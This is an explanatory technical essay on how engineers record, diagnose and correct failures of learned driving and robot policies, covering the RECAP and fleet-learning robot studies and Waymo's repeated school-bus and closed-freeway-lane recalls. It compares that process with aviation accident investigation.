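Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres a second at night drives past three cones lying on their sides, enters a closed lane and narrowly misses a road worker. To correct the fault, engineers have to record the incident, pick it out from a huge amount of ordinary driving, find its cause and work out what the car should have done. They then retrain the policy, run the regression tests and release the new version.

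### Recording the failure

Engineers need to be able to run the same decision again, so the car should store:

- the exact versions of the policy, the run-time check and the map, and the sensors' calibration
- the sensor readings that the policy received, with the time of each, including any older pictures it was still using
- the route and any advice from remote staff
- the start and end time of each decision, and any random numbers the policy used
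- the commands to the actuators and the car's measured movement

It is easy to leave timing out of a replay. Suppose an overloaded computer took 240 milliseconds to make a decision that normally takes 40, so the car travelled an extra 2.4 metres before it began to steer around some cones. If engineers replay the camera images on an idle computer, the policy steers in time and the fault does not recur.

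Engineers can check a recording by feeding it to the version of the policy that drove the car. If the policy doesn't return the path the car took, something is missing or has changed. Compression is one possible cause. At one byte per pixel, seven 5-megapixel cameras running at 36 frames a second produce about 38 gigabytes in 30 seconds. Compression makes the video practical to upload, but it also alters the pictures and may remove details such as a dim cone on wet tarmac.

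*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study in which up to 96 robots trained one shared policy, points out that when a robot's control program crashes and restarts, an action computed for the old program can arrive late. No error message would appear, but the log would pair the action with a picture from a different moment, and the policy would train on the mismatch. To prevent this, the study's system labels every request with the robot, program, episode and step, adds the policy version to the reply, and discards replies meant for an earlier program.

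The same system throws away the unfinished recording when a robot's program crashes. That does little harm to training, but in a car it would destroy the evidence of what caused the crash. A car needs to save its data continuously, on storage that survives a failure of the main computer.

### Selecting what to review

Tesla's fleet produces 500 years of driving each day, which would take about 550,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. Tesla's cars therefore run *triggers*, small programs that save a recording when a condition is met. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described 221 triggers that the company had used while developing a system that worked without radar. One responded when the camera and radar disagreed, and another when the brake lights ahead seemed to be on although the vehicle was speeding up.

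Triggers are easy to run and understand, but they find only the kinds of events that somebody thought to describe. A trigger for hard braking would miss the car in the closed lane, because the car never braked. In a supervised car, the driver would probably have taken over, and a driver takeover is one of the most useful triggers. Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so a company that removes its drivers loses its best source of failure reports.

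*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes Waymo's "outer learning loop", in which a learned *critic*, a model that scores how well a car drove, flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the policy on them, tests the new version in simulation with the critic checking the result, and puts it through a safety review before release. A critic can flag an awkward merge that no engineer wrote a trigger for. It can also use a larger network than fits in a car, and images recorded after the event. For example, the critic may flag a drive because a worker comes clearly into view two seconds after the car enters the lane.

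The critic's main weakness is that it can miss the same problems as the policy, because Waymo builds both from the same foundation model. If that model treats fallen cones as harmless litter, the critic may interpret the car's path as smooth driving in an open lane and give it a high score. It could then also approve a correction that doesn't work.

Reports from outside the company help to estimate how much the critic misses. Suppose it flags 40 drives into closed lanes in a month, while road workers and police report 10, and four incidents are on both lists. The critic found four of the 10 reported incidents, so it probably finds about 40% of all of them. The estimated total is

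$$\frac{40 \times 10}{4} = 100$$

The two lists together contain only 46 incidents, so about 54 went unnoticed. This estimate is rough because only four incidents appear on both lists, and it is too low if people mostly report conspicuous incidents that the critic also finds easily. Engineers can also have people review a random sample of drives past roadworks, chosen regardless of triggers or scores. This can reveal failures of any kind, but finding none in 300 drives only rules out failure rates above 1%.

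Failures that software doesn't recognise limit recovery as well as selection. In *ReCoVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small correcting policies for robot failures such as a dropped can or a vegetable in the wrong bowl. A vision-language model looks at five pictures taken 15 seconds apart and chooses which correction to use. In simulation, this raised average success on three tasks from 36.7% to 66.7%. But if the failure isn't one of the types found in simulation, the robot carries on with its original policy.

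### Finding the cause

Engineers can rebuild the closed-lane incident in a simulator and change one thing at a time. Suppose that at night the policy enters the lane in none of 100 runs with every cone upright, in 3 with one cone down and in 62 with three down, but in only 5 with three down in daylight. The failure seems to need both the fallen cones and the darkness, so training on a general collection of roadworks recordings would do little to fix it.

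If the policy also outputs a list of objects, engineers can check whether it includes the cones. If the cones are missing, the encoder probably failed to pick them out. If they are listed but the path still crosses them, the fault is in a later stage, as it was for the planners that detected a stopped vehicle and then drove into it. Engineers should also find out why the run-time check didn't reject the path, because retraining the policy won't fix the check.

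They can then search old recordings for scenes with similar features. The search might find 200 drives past fallen cones, including 30 in which the car began to drift towards the closed lane before correcting itself. Those recordings show that the incident wasn't isolated, and they provide more varied training data than one night at one set of roadworks.

The next step is to find a better action. A person can draw a path on the recording, or a planner with access to the whole recording can compute one, an approach similar to DAgger. Waymo's loop generates alternatives and tries them in simulation, so the results depend on how accurately the simulator predicts what other drivers do. Engineers can also let a robot arm make many attempts and learn from the outcomes.

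### Learning from outcomes with RECAP

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published a method of this kind called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, start with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, the procedure is:

1. Train the policy on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let robots attempt it. A person labels every attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
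3. Train a second network, the *value function*, on all the attempts to predict how well things will go from any given moment.
4. Use it to work out whether each recorded action made the outcome better or worse than expected.
5. Retrain the policy on all the data, with each action labelled "positive" or "negative".
6. Run the policy with the label set to "positive", and return to step 2 if it still isn't good enough.

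The value function $V$ learns from a simple score. Every time step costs 1, a success ends the attempt at no further cost, and a failure adds a large penalty. A high value therefore means that the robot is likely to succeed soon. The *advantage* of an action compares the value before it with the costs and value over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score at step $i$ and $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$. After the initial training, Amin and colleagues use $N = 50$, which is one second of movement.

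Suppose a robot is making espresso and the value is −3,000. A second later it has scored −50. If the attempt is going as expected, the value is now −2,950 and the advantage is 0. If the robot has moved unusually fast and the value is −2,900, the advantage is 50. If the metal filter holder has slipped in the gripper and the value has fallen to −3,400, the advantage is −450. The policy therefore gets a much more precise signal about which second went wrong, even though the person only labeled the whole attempt.

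The software labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold, usually set so that about 40% of the new data passes. Like π0.7's quality labels, these labels let the policy learn from the bad actions too. Amin and colleagues compared this labeling with two other methods on the same data. One gave low-advantage actions less weight and produced a slower robot. The other was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which trained stably only when each update was very small and then performed poorly.

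An action labeled better than expected can still be bad, and the right action can't be labeled if no attempt or correction includes it. RECAP also marks every human correction as positive, although experts make mistakes. When training on corrections, *Learning from Fleet Experience* drops the first moments after each takeover because people hesitate or move the controls abruptly.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making double espressos and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. Their main baseline was the same model trained only on demonstrations.

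| Task | New attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds, no corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Successes per hour more than doubled, failure rate roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | Successes per hour more than doubled, failure rate roughly halved |
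| Boxes | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections per round, two rounds | Successes per hour doubled |

Success rates were above 90% for every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. In a separate test, the team tried to correct one fault, which was that the robot folded T-shirts with the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, the robot learned this without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned from its own results.

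Halving the failure rate is a big improvement in a café. If every round of RECAP did this, a robot that fails in 10% of attempts would need ten rounds to get to one failure in 10,000. At that rate, 600 new attempts would contain 0.06 failures on average, so most rounds of that size would have none to learn from. A small fleet can remove common failures this way, but finding rare ones takes a large fleet or a deliberate search in simulation.

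### Pooling experience from 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, tests what a larger fleet adds. The robots share one policy, already trained on demonstrations and human corrections. They then practise without further corrections, though people still label each attempt and reset the scene.

The policy copies actions only from successful attempts, but failures determine which of those it practises most. When a robot fails, the software takes the pictures and joint positions from the three seconds just before the recorded failure. It finds the ten most similar moments in the whole fleet's successful attempts and adds a second of movement on either side of each. The policy then trains on those stretches more often. For example, if a robot fails to get a charger into a socket, the policy gets extra practice on successful insertions by any of the robots.

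Each short chunk of actions $i$ has a weight $w_i$ that sets how often the policy trains on it. After each search, the weight changes to

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the fraction of the chunk inside a matching stretch. A new chunk starts at 0.5. One full match raises it to 1.44, while a chunk with no match falls to 0.44, so the policy trains on the matched one about 3.3 times as often. A chunk that matches every time approaches a weight of 8.3. When a type of failure stops occurring, the extra practice fades.

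The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. The human operators in the last column controlled the robots remotely.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | RECAP | Fleet method | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
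| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The average failure rate fell from 19.0% to 2.7%. The flower result changed by only one attempt, which could easily be chance, but the gains on the other tasks are too large to be chance. With two failures in 120 attempts at packing a phone, the true failure rate for that task could still be about 5%.

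The comparison with RECAP is much less convincing. The team ran only one round of RECAP, from a policy that had never trained with advantage labels, and replaced its general value function with a smaller one for each task. RECAP also had far less new data. For packing a phone, it got 458 new attempts on top of the earlier correction data, while the 96 robots made 9,834 in one day. The table shows that the fleet method works well with many robots. A fair test would give both methods the same attempts and let RECAP run for several rounds.

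It is also hard to tell how much the robots benefit from one another's failures. Success at packing a phone rose with the size of the fleet, from 50.8% with four robots to 86.7% with 16 and 98.3% with 96. But each robot practised for the same time, so 96 robots produced about 24 times as much data as four. In a separate test with 16 robots, turning off the search for similar moments cut success from 86.7% to 64.2%. Failures therefore help in choosing what to practise, and the improvement carries over to robots that took no part. These results don't separate the effect of a robot's own failures from the effect of other robots' failures.

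A direct test would keep the number of attempts and the collection of successes the same, and change only which robots' failures start a search. If failures from 16 robots produced a better policy than the same number of failures from one robot, the robots would be learning from one another's mistakes. That seems likely, because even robots of the same model differed widely. Two of the 96 succeeded in most of their attempts, and two others failed in most of theirs.

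The three-second window is a weakness in long tasks. Packing a phone takes two or three minutes, and a badly placed manual may not cause a problem until much later, when the lid won't close. The search would then find successful lid closings, but the policy needs practice at placing the manual. RECAP's value function can in principle detect the mistake when it happens, provided that the mistake's effect is visible.

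### How retraining causes new failures

The four-robot result was much worse than no training at all, with the policy falling from 79.2% to 50.8%. In an earlier stage of the same study, training on corrections from a single robot cut success at assembling a stool from 63.3% to 1.7% on the two test robots. The team suggests that the policy overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. RECAP's box-assembling robot also completed fewer boxes per hour after its first round, then improved in the second.

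One cause is *forgetting*. A policy's skills share parameters, so training on new data about fallen cones can damage its other skills. The usual remedy is to mix old recordings with the new ones. RECAP also starts each round from the original pretrained model, so that small changes don't build up. But mixing protects only the skills that the mixture covers. If a training run uses 10 million examples and a situation makes up one in a million of the recordings, the policy trains on it about ten times. Engineers can add more examples of rare skills they know about, but they may not notice that a skill is missing until the policy fails.

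Adding more rare examples causes a different problem, because the policy can come to expect them everywhere. Suppose fallen cones appear in one roadside scene in 10,000, and engineers raise their share of the training data to one in ten. Now the car's camera picks up an orange shape that looks ten times as much like a cone as like a plastic bag. With the real frequencies, the odds of a cone are

$$10 \times \frac{1}{9{,}999} \approx 0.001$$

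so the probability is about 0.1%. With the training frequencies, the odds are $10 \times 1/9 = 1.1$, a probability of 53%. The retrained car may brake hard for bags and risk a collision from behind. Engineers could restore the true frequencies by giving each added example a thousandth of the normal weight, but the policy would then barely learn from them. A better remedy is to add harmless lookalikes, such as orange bags and cones stacked beside an open lane. This works only for the lookalikes that somebody thinks of.

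The retrained policy then has to pass the regression tests. Engineers store the closed-lane scene as a closed-loop test, in which the car must stay out of the closed lane without making the car behind it brake too hard. One run isn't enough for a policy that starts from random noise. If it still enters the lane one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single run but only a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row. Running 10,000 stored 20-second tests 30 times each takes about 1,700 hours of simulated driving.

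Policies can also learn to pass these tests by a *shortcut*. A policy trained on the exact scene in the test may learn to move left at the billboard beside those roadworks and still fail everywhere else. Engineers can prevent this by testing on versions of the scene kept out of the training data, with a different street, different lighting and other cones knocked down. But these tests also become less reliable with repeated use, because when engineers choose the best of many policies, the winner may just have been lucky. If 20 equally good policies each have a 90% chance of passing each of 20 hidden scenes, there is about a 92% chance that at least one passes them all. Engineers therefore need fresh scenes for the final choice, and good ones take work to make.

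A version that passes the stored tests still needs a staged release, with the old version ready to reinstall. The tests cover only known failures, and some of Waymo's cars repeated a failure after the company had tried to correct it.

### Alternatives to retraining

Engineers don't have to retrain the policy to keep cars out of the closed lane.

| Correction | In this example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
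|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating domain | Avoid roadworks at night | Protects people before anyone knows the cause | The car may come across roadworks that nobody has reported |
| Map change | Mark this closure and route cars around it | Precise and easy to undo | Protects only at places on the map |
| Rule | Treat any row of cones, standing or fallen, as a barrier | Engineers can read it and test it directly | Fails if the software misses the cones, or if a worker waves cars through |
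| Retraining | Train on many layouts with fallen cones | Can work for layouts that nobody described | Can change unrelated behaviour |

Narrowing the operating domain is usually the best first step because it is quick and only some trips are lost. A map change loses fewer trips, but it has to be made quickly. If roadworks last eight hours and the map shows them after two, a quarter of the passes happen without a warning. A rule makes sense when people can state the right behaviour in a sentence, while retraining makes more sense when the behaviour depends on many details, as it does in deciding when to merge past an untidy row of cones in heavy traffic.

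*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for robot arms that falls between a rule and retraining. When a robot is about to knock a mug against a coffee machine, for example, a person takes over, completes the movement and explains the correction in words. A vision-language model turns the movement and explanation into a short program with two main parts. One determines when the correction applies, such as while the mug is close to the machine, and the other gives each movement a penalty that rises as the mug gets too near.

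The program has to score the person's movement as better than the movement the robot made just before the takeover. If it doesn't, the model revises the program. The policy never changes. When the correction applies, the policy proposes several chunks of actions, the software predicts how each would move the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the best score.

In simulation, this method succeeded in 84% of 25 new mug scenes after eight corrections. A policy retrained on at least as many corrections succeeded in 28%. The program works well in new scenes because it refers to the mug and the machine, wherever they are, while the retrained policy learned from only a few examples of particular movements. But the simulated robot used the simulator's own physics to predict the result of each action, and a real robot's predictions are less accurate. On three tasks with a real arm, the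 robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

The programs can't describe forces, such as how hard to press a lid, and the robot can choose only from the movements proposed to it. If all of them hit the machine, it will still choose one that does. The method would be poor for teaching a new skill, but it works well for stopping a known mistake while engineers collect enough data to retrain.

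Rules and programs also become harder to manage as they build up. A car with 200 of them has 19,900 pairs that might conflict. For example, one rule may forbid crossing a line of cones while another requires the car to make way for an ambulance. After retraining the policy, engineers can switch off each rule in simulation to see whether it is still needed. If the policy now handles the scenes a rule was written for, including versions it has never trained on, they can consider removing the rule. Where a mistake could kill someone, it may be worth keeping the rule anyway as a separate check.

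## Checking that a correction has held: Waymo's school buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo has twice updated its fleet to correct a known fault, and both times its cars later made the same kind of mistake again. In one case they drove past stopped school buses, and in the other into freeway lanes closed for construction. Neither series of incidents is known to have injured anyone. Both are unusually well documented because a company that recalls vehicles has to report dates and causes to the government.

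### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars were also designed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes made the software treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car then drove on while the stop arm was still out.

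Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when its monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 miles an hour and then kept going. The same month, an Atlanta television station showed a video of another car driving around a bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a car that had passed close to children getting off a bus. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought other cases were very likely.

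Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October, and the company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software, and listed 12 police citations linked to the fault. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

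Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo had said the software was updated, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since the installation took until the 17th. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January Austin's count had risen from 19 to 23, and Atlanta had recorded nine.

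On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query isn't a finding that the correction failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

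### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents began about five months after Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways. The spring dates in this table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Kelety the details of what happened on 5 and 6 November, which are reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The details for 9 November come from Boursorama's translation of a Reuters story, *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

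| Date in 2026 | Event | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information on closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again on 19 May and files a recall on 17 June |
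| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways | All of them have the new software by 29 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on US 101, near Burlingame | Waymo narrows its approved freeway driving on 6 November |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | A video of it spreads on social media |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November |

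Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the company's filing, though some news reports say July. In the filing, Waymo attributes the incursions to cars "failing to recognize the construction zone", giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The remedy was meant to improve recognition, change the priorities and slow a car that detected it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

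The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to the DMV statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and followed the corrections made after May. To get its permission back, Waymo has to show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company stopped its freeway rides in every other state on the day of the order, but it still tests on freeways outside California with a specialist behind the wheel.

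Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers 4,488 vehicles and lists 11 incursions into closed lanes since 1 October, eight of them by 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo described the cause only as "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It was still working on the remedy when the filing became public on 24 November.

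The other recall followed a crash on 8 May. An officer directing traffic had signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished installing the correction for this recall on 6 November, six months after the crash.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose failures came once a week before a correction and the cars meet the hazard just as often afterwards. By the $3/n$ rule, $n$ weeks without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the new rate at $3/n$ a week. To claim at least a tenfold reduction, engineers need that limit to be no higher than 0.1 a week:

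$$\frac{3}{n} \le 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 30 \text{ weeks}$$

Three weeks without a failure would be enough to show that the failure rate had fallen at all. But a correction that cut failures exactly tenfold would pass the 30-week test only one time in 20. A correction would have to cut failures about 43-fold to have an even chance of passing.

Exposure should be counted in school bus encounters rather than weeks, though, because a car can't pass a school bus illegally when the schools are closed. Peña put Waymo's school bus encounters at "thousands" a week. If the number is 3,000, one failure a week is one in 3,000 encounters, and confirming a tenfold reduction requires 90,000 encounters without a failure. If 11 of the 30 weeks fall in the summer holidays, the cars have only 57,000 encounters. The upper limit on the failure rate is then one in 19,000, which supports a reduction of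 about sixfold. A fleet that doubled in size could reach 90,000 encounters in 15 school weeks.

The encounters also have to test whether a car stays stopped. Encounters with a bus that is driving with its lights off don't test this, and Peña's figure doesn't separate them from the encounters that do.

Encounters with closed lanes are often not independent either. Thirteen cars entered construction zones in April and May, but on only three days, so engineers should count closures rather than cars.

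### Testing Waymo's two corrections

If citations were a reliable count of failures, Waymo's claim about school buses would pass the test. The 12 citations it linked to the fault came in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. About 32 weeks passed between the end of March and NHTSA's announcement on 9 November 2026, and roughly 21 of them were school weeks. With no citations in those 21 weeks, the upper limit on the rate is 3/21, or 0.14 a week, about a twelfth of the old rate.

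But a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it, and the first violation Waymo found didn't lead to a citation. Waymo hasn't published how many stopped buses its cars met in those weeks. Waymo is also the only source for the figure.

Taken at face value, the clean record since March makes the November 2025 correction look worse. The faulty software was on most cars for about nine weeks before the correction was complete. If the failures stopped at the end of March, the later ones all fell within about 15 school weeks. NHTSA counted more incidents after the correction than before it, so if $r$ is the new weekly rate divided by the old one,

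$$15r > 9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > 0.6$$

The correction would then have cut the weekly rate by less than 40%. If the failures continued until November 2026, they were spread over about 35 school weeks and the rate could have fallen by nearly three quarters, but many of them did not lead to citations. Either way, a tenfold reduction in November 2025 is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's count, unless the cars met far more buses afterwards or people reported a much larger share of the violations. Waymo's later, undescribed improvements are a more likely explanation for whatever happened after March.

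Austin's own count is too small to show whether the correction reduced violations. The school district recorded 19 in roughly the first 14 weeks of the school year, then four in about six school weeks up to late January. That is half the earlier rate, but with only four incidents the true change could be anything from an eightfold fall to none.

The June correction plainly didn't remove the hazard on freeways, but it is less clear that anyone could have known this sooner. Waymo's published count starts on 1 October, so we don't know whether the 14 weeks after the return had any incursions. Even if they had none, that would have been weak evidence that the correction had worked. In the 27 weeks before the May pause, incursions happened on at least three days, or one every nine weeks. At that rate, there would be about a one in five chance of 14 weeks without an incursion even with no correction,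 and it would take 270 weeks without one to support a tenfold reduction.

Companies won't wait five years, so they have to create more encounters. Test drivers could take cars past every freeway closure in a city each night, and engineers could count each layout once. The DMV hasn't published how many such encounters it will ask for.

The change of 6 November, which was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, failed much faster. There had been eight incursions in the previous 37 days, about one every five days. Three more happened in the five days before the freeway rides stopped. If the change had made incursions ten times rarer, the chance of even one in those five days would have been at most 10%. Waymo hasn't explained how it chose which stretches to avoid.

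### Why a corrected fault comes back

The simplest explanation is that the engineers corrected the wrong thing, or only one of several. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found good evidence of this in Austin. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and one of them, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

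The November correction stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the stop arm. It could have done that perfectly without affecting a wrong answer from Michigan. Atlanta's count raises a similar doubt. Blad reports that its nine violations date from May 2025 onwards, but Waymo blames software it released in late August. If any of the nine happened in May, there was probably another fault.

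The tests may also have been too narrow. Waymo's safety committee decided on the correction on 30 October 2025, and the first cars had it six days later, after what the company calls "successful validation". If the engineers tested the correction mostly on scenes from the known violations, it could have passed all of them and still failed when a bus was on the far side of a five-lane road. If so, later failures would have the same cause as the old ones but happen in street layouts that the tests left out.

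If the simulator were inaccurate, the car would instead pass a scene in simulation and fail the same scene on the road. The simulation also has to include the remote staff and their mistakes. If the simulated helper always gives the right answer, the simulation will never reproduce the failure of 12 January.

New conditions are a weaker explanation for the freeways. Cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in both May and November, so new cities can't be the whole reason, though Waymo had added freeway rides in Miami in May and Austin in September. The November recall also covers its sixth-generation cars, which the June one didn't. A later software release may have undone the correction. That would not be surprising, since the school bus fault came from an update that made an older feature dangerous.

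More driving also produces more incidents at the same failure rate. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per mile has been falling. Growth could account for some of the later school bus incidents, but it explains the freeway incursions poorly. There were 11 in the six weeks up to 11 November, compared with 13 listed for the 27 weeks before the May pause. The weekly rate was therefore about four times as high, while the number of vehicles recalled rose only from 3,871 in June to 4,488 in November. At a constant failure rate, each car would have had to meet more than three times as many closures per week. The increase may simply reflect a more thorough search for incidents by Waymo, whose June filing mentions "other events" without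 counting them.

Somebody with Waymo's logs could distinguish between most of these explanations by rerunning each incident with the software from before and after the correction. If both versions fail for the same reason, the correction was too narrow. If the new version fails for a different reason, the diagnosis was incomplete. If the new version passes in simulation after failing on the road, the simulator or the recording is at fault. Outsiders can't do this because the public record lacks the total number of school bus incidents, the number of encounters, the software version in each case and the scenarios Waymo tested.

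### Failure of the loop, or success of the people around it

A critic of Waymo can argue that the company knew about both hazards, had the recordings, wrote corrections, tested them and put them on every affected car, yet the cars repeated the errors. Waymo's learning loop is meant to catch this kind of failure. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after 11 in six weeks. A low average crash rate doesn't answer the criticism either, because the criticism concerns two particular situations with children or road workers close by.

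The more favourable reading is that the safeguards outside the car worked. Cameras on school buses recorded the problem, and a television station, two school districts and a state regulator all noticed it. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving in April and again in May, within a day or so of the incidents. California then stopped it altogether, before any of the November incursions had caused a collision. Waymo also points out that a car passing a school bus has all its sensors working and would still brake for a child.

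Both readings are partly right, but the second relies on luck more than it seems to. If 24% of incursions led to a collision, a run of 11 without one would happen one time in 20. The absence of injuries is therefore weak evidence that the incursions were harmless. Whether outsiders report a problem also depends on the hazard. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record every vehicle that passes illegally, and a closed freeway lane is full of workers and police. A quiet street has no comparable observers to report a car that regularly comes too close to cyclists.

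### What aviation does differently

In American aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents separately from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules. Manufacturers and airlines take part and supply data, but the NTSB determines and publishes the probable cause. It aims to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame. Airliners must carry flight recorders, so investigators don't depend on the airline's choice of what to save. Pilots can also report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, and doing so gives them some protection from penalties.

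The school bus case has part of this arrangement. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents, with Waymo and the school district as parties. Seven weeks after the 12 January incident, it reported that the remote agent had given a wrong answer, a cause that doesn't appear in Waymo's recall report. The NTSB has not yet published its final conclusions. The public explanation for the closed-lane case, by contrast, comes almost entirely from Waymo.

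Copying aviation wouldn't be enough. A full accident investigation often takes a year or more, and by then a robotaxi company has replaced its software many times. To find out why the software failed, investigators would need the old version and a way to run it.

Aviation has also had a correction that didn't hold. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the same fault recurred. Investigators were still working when a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months, until Boeing changed the software.

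Someone therefore needs the power to stop the machine during an investigation. The DMV had that power over California's freeways and used it. Austin's school district, which had no such power, asked Waymo in November 2025 to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. By late January 2026, four more violations were on record and the district was still making the same request.
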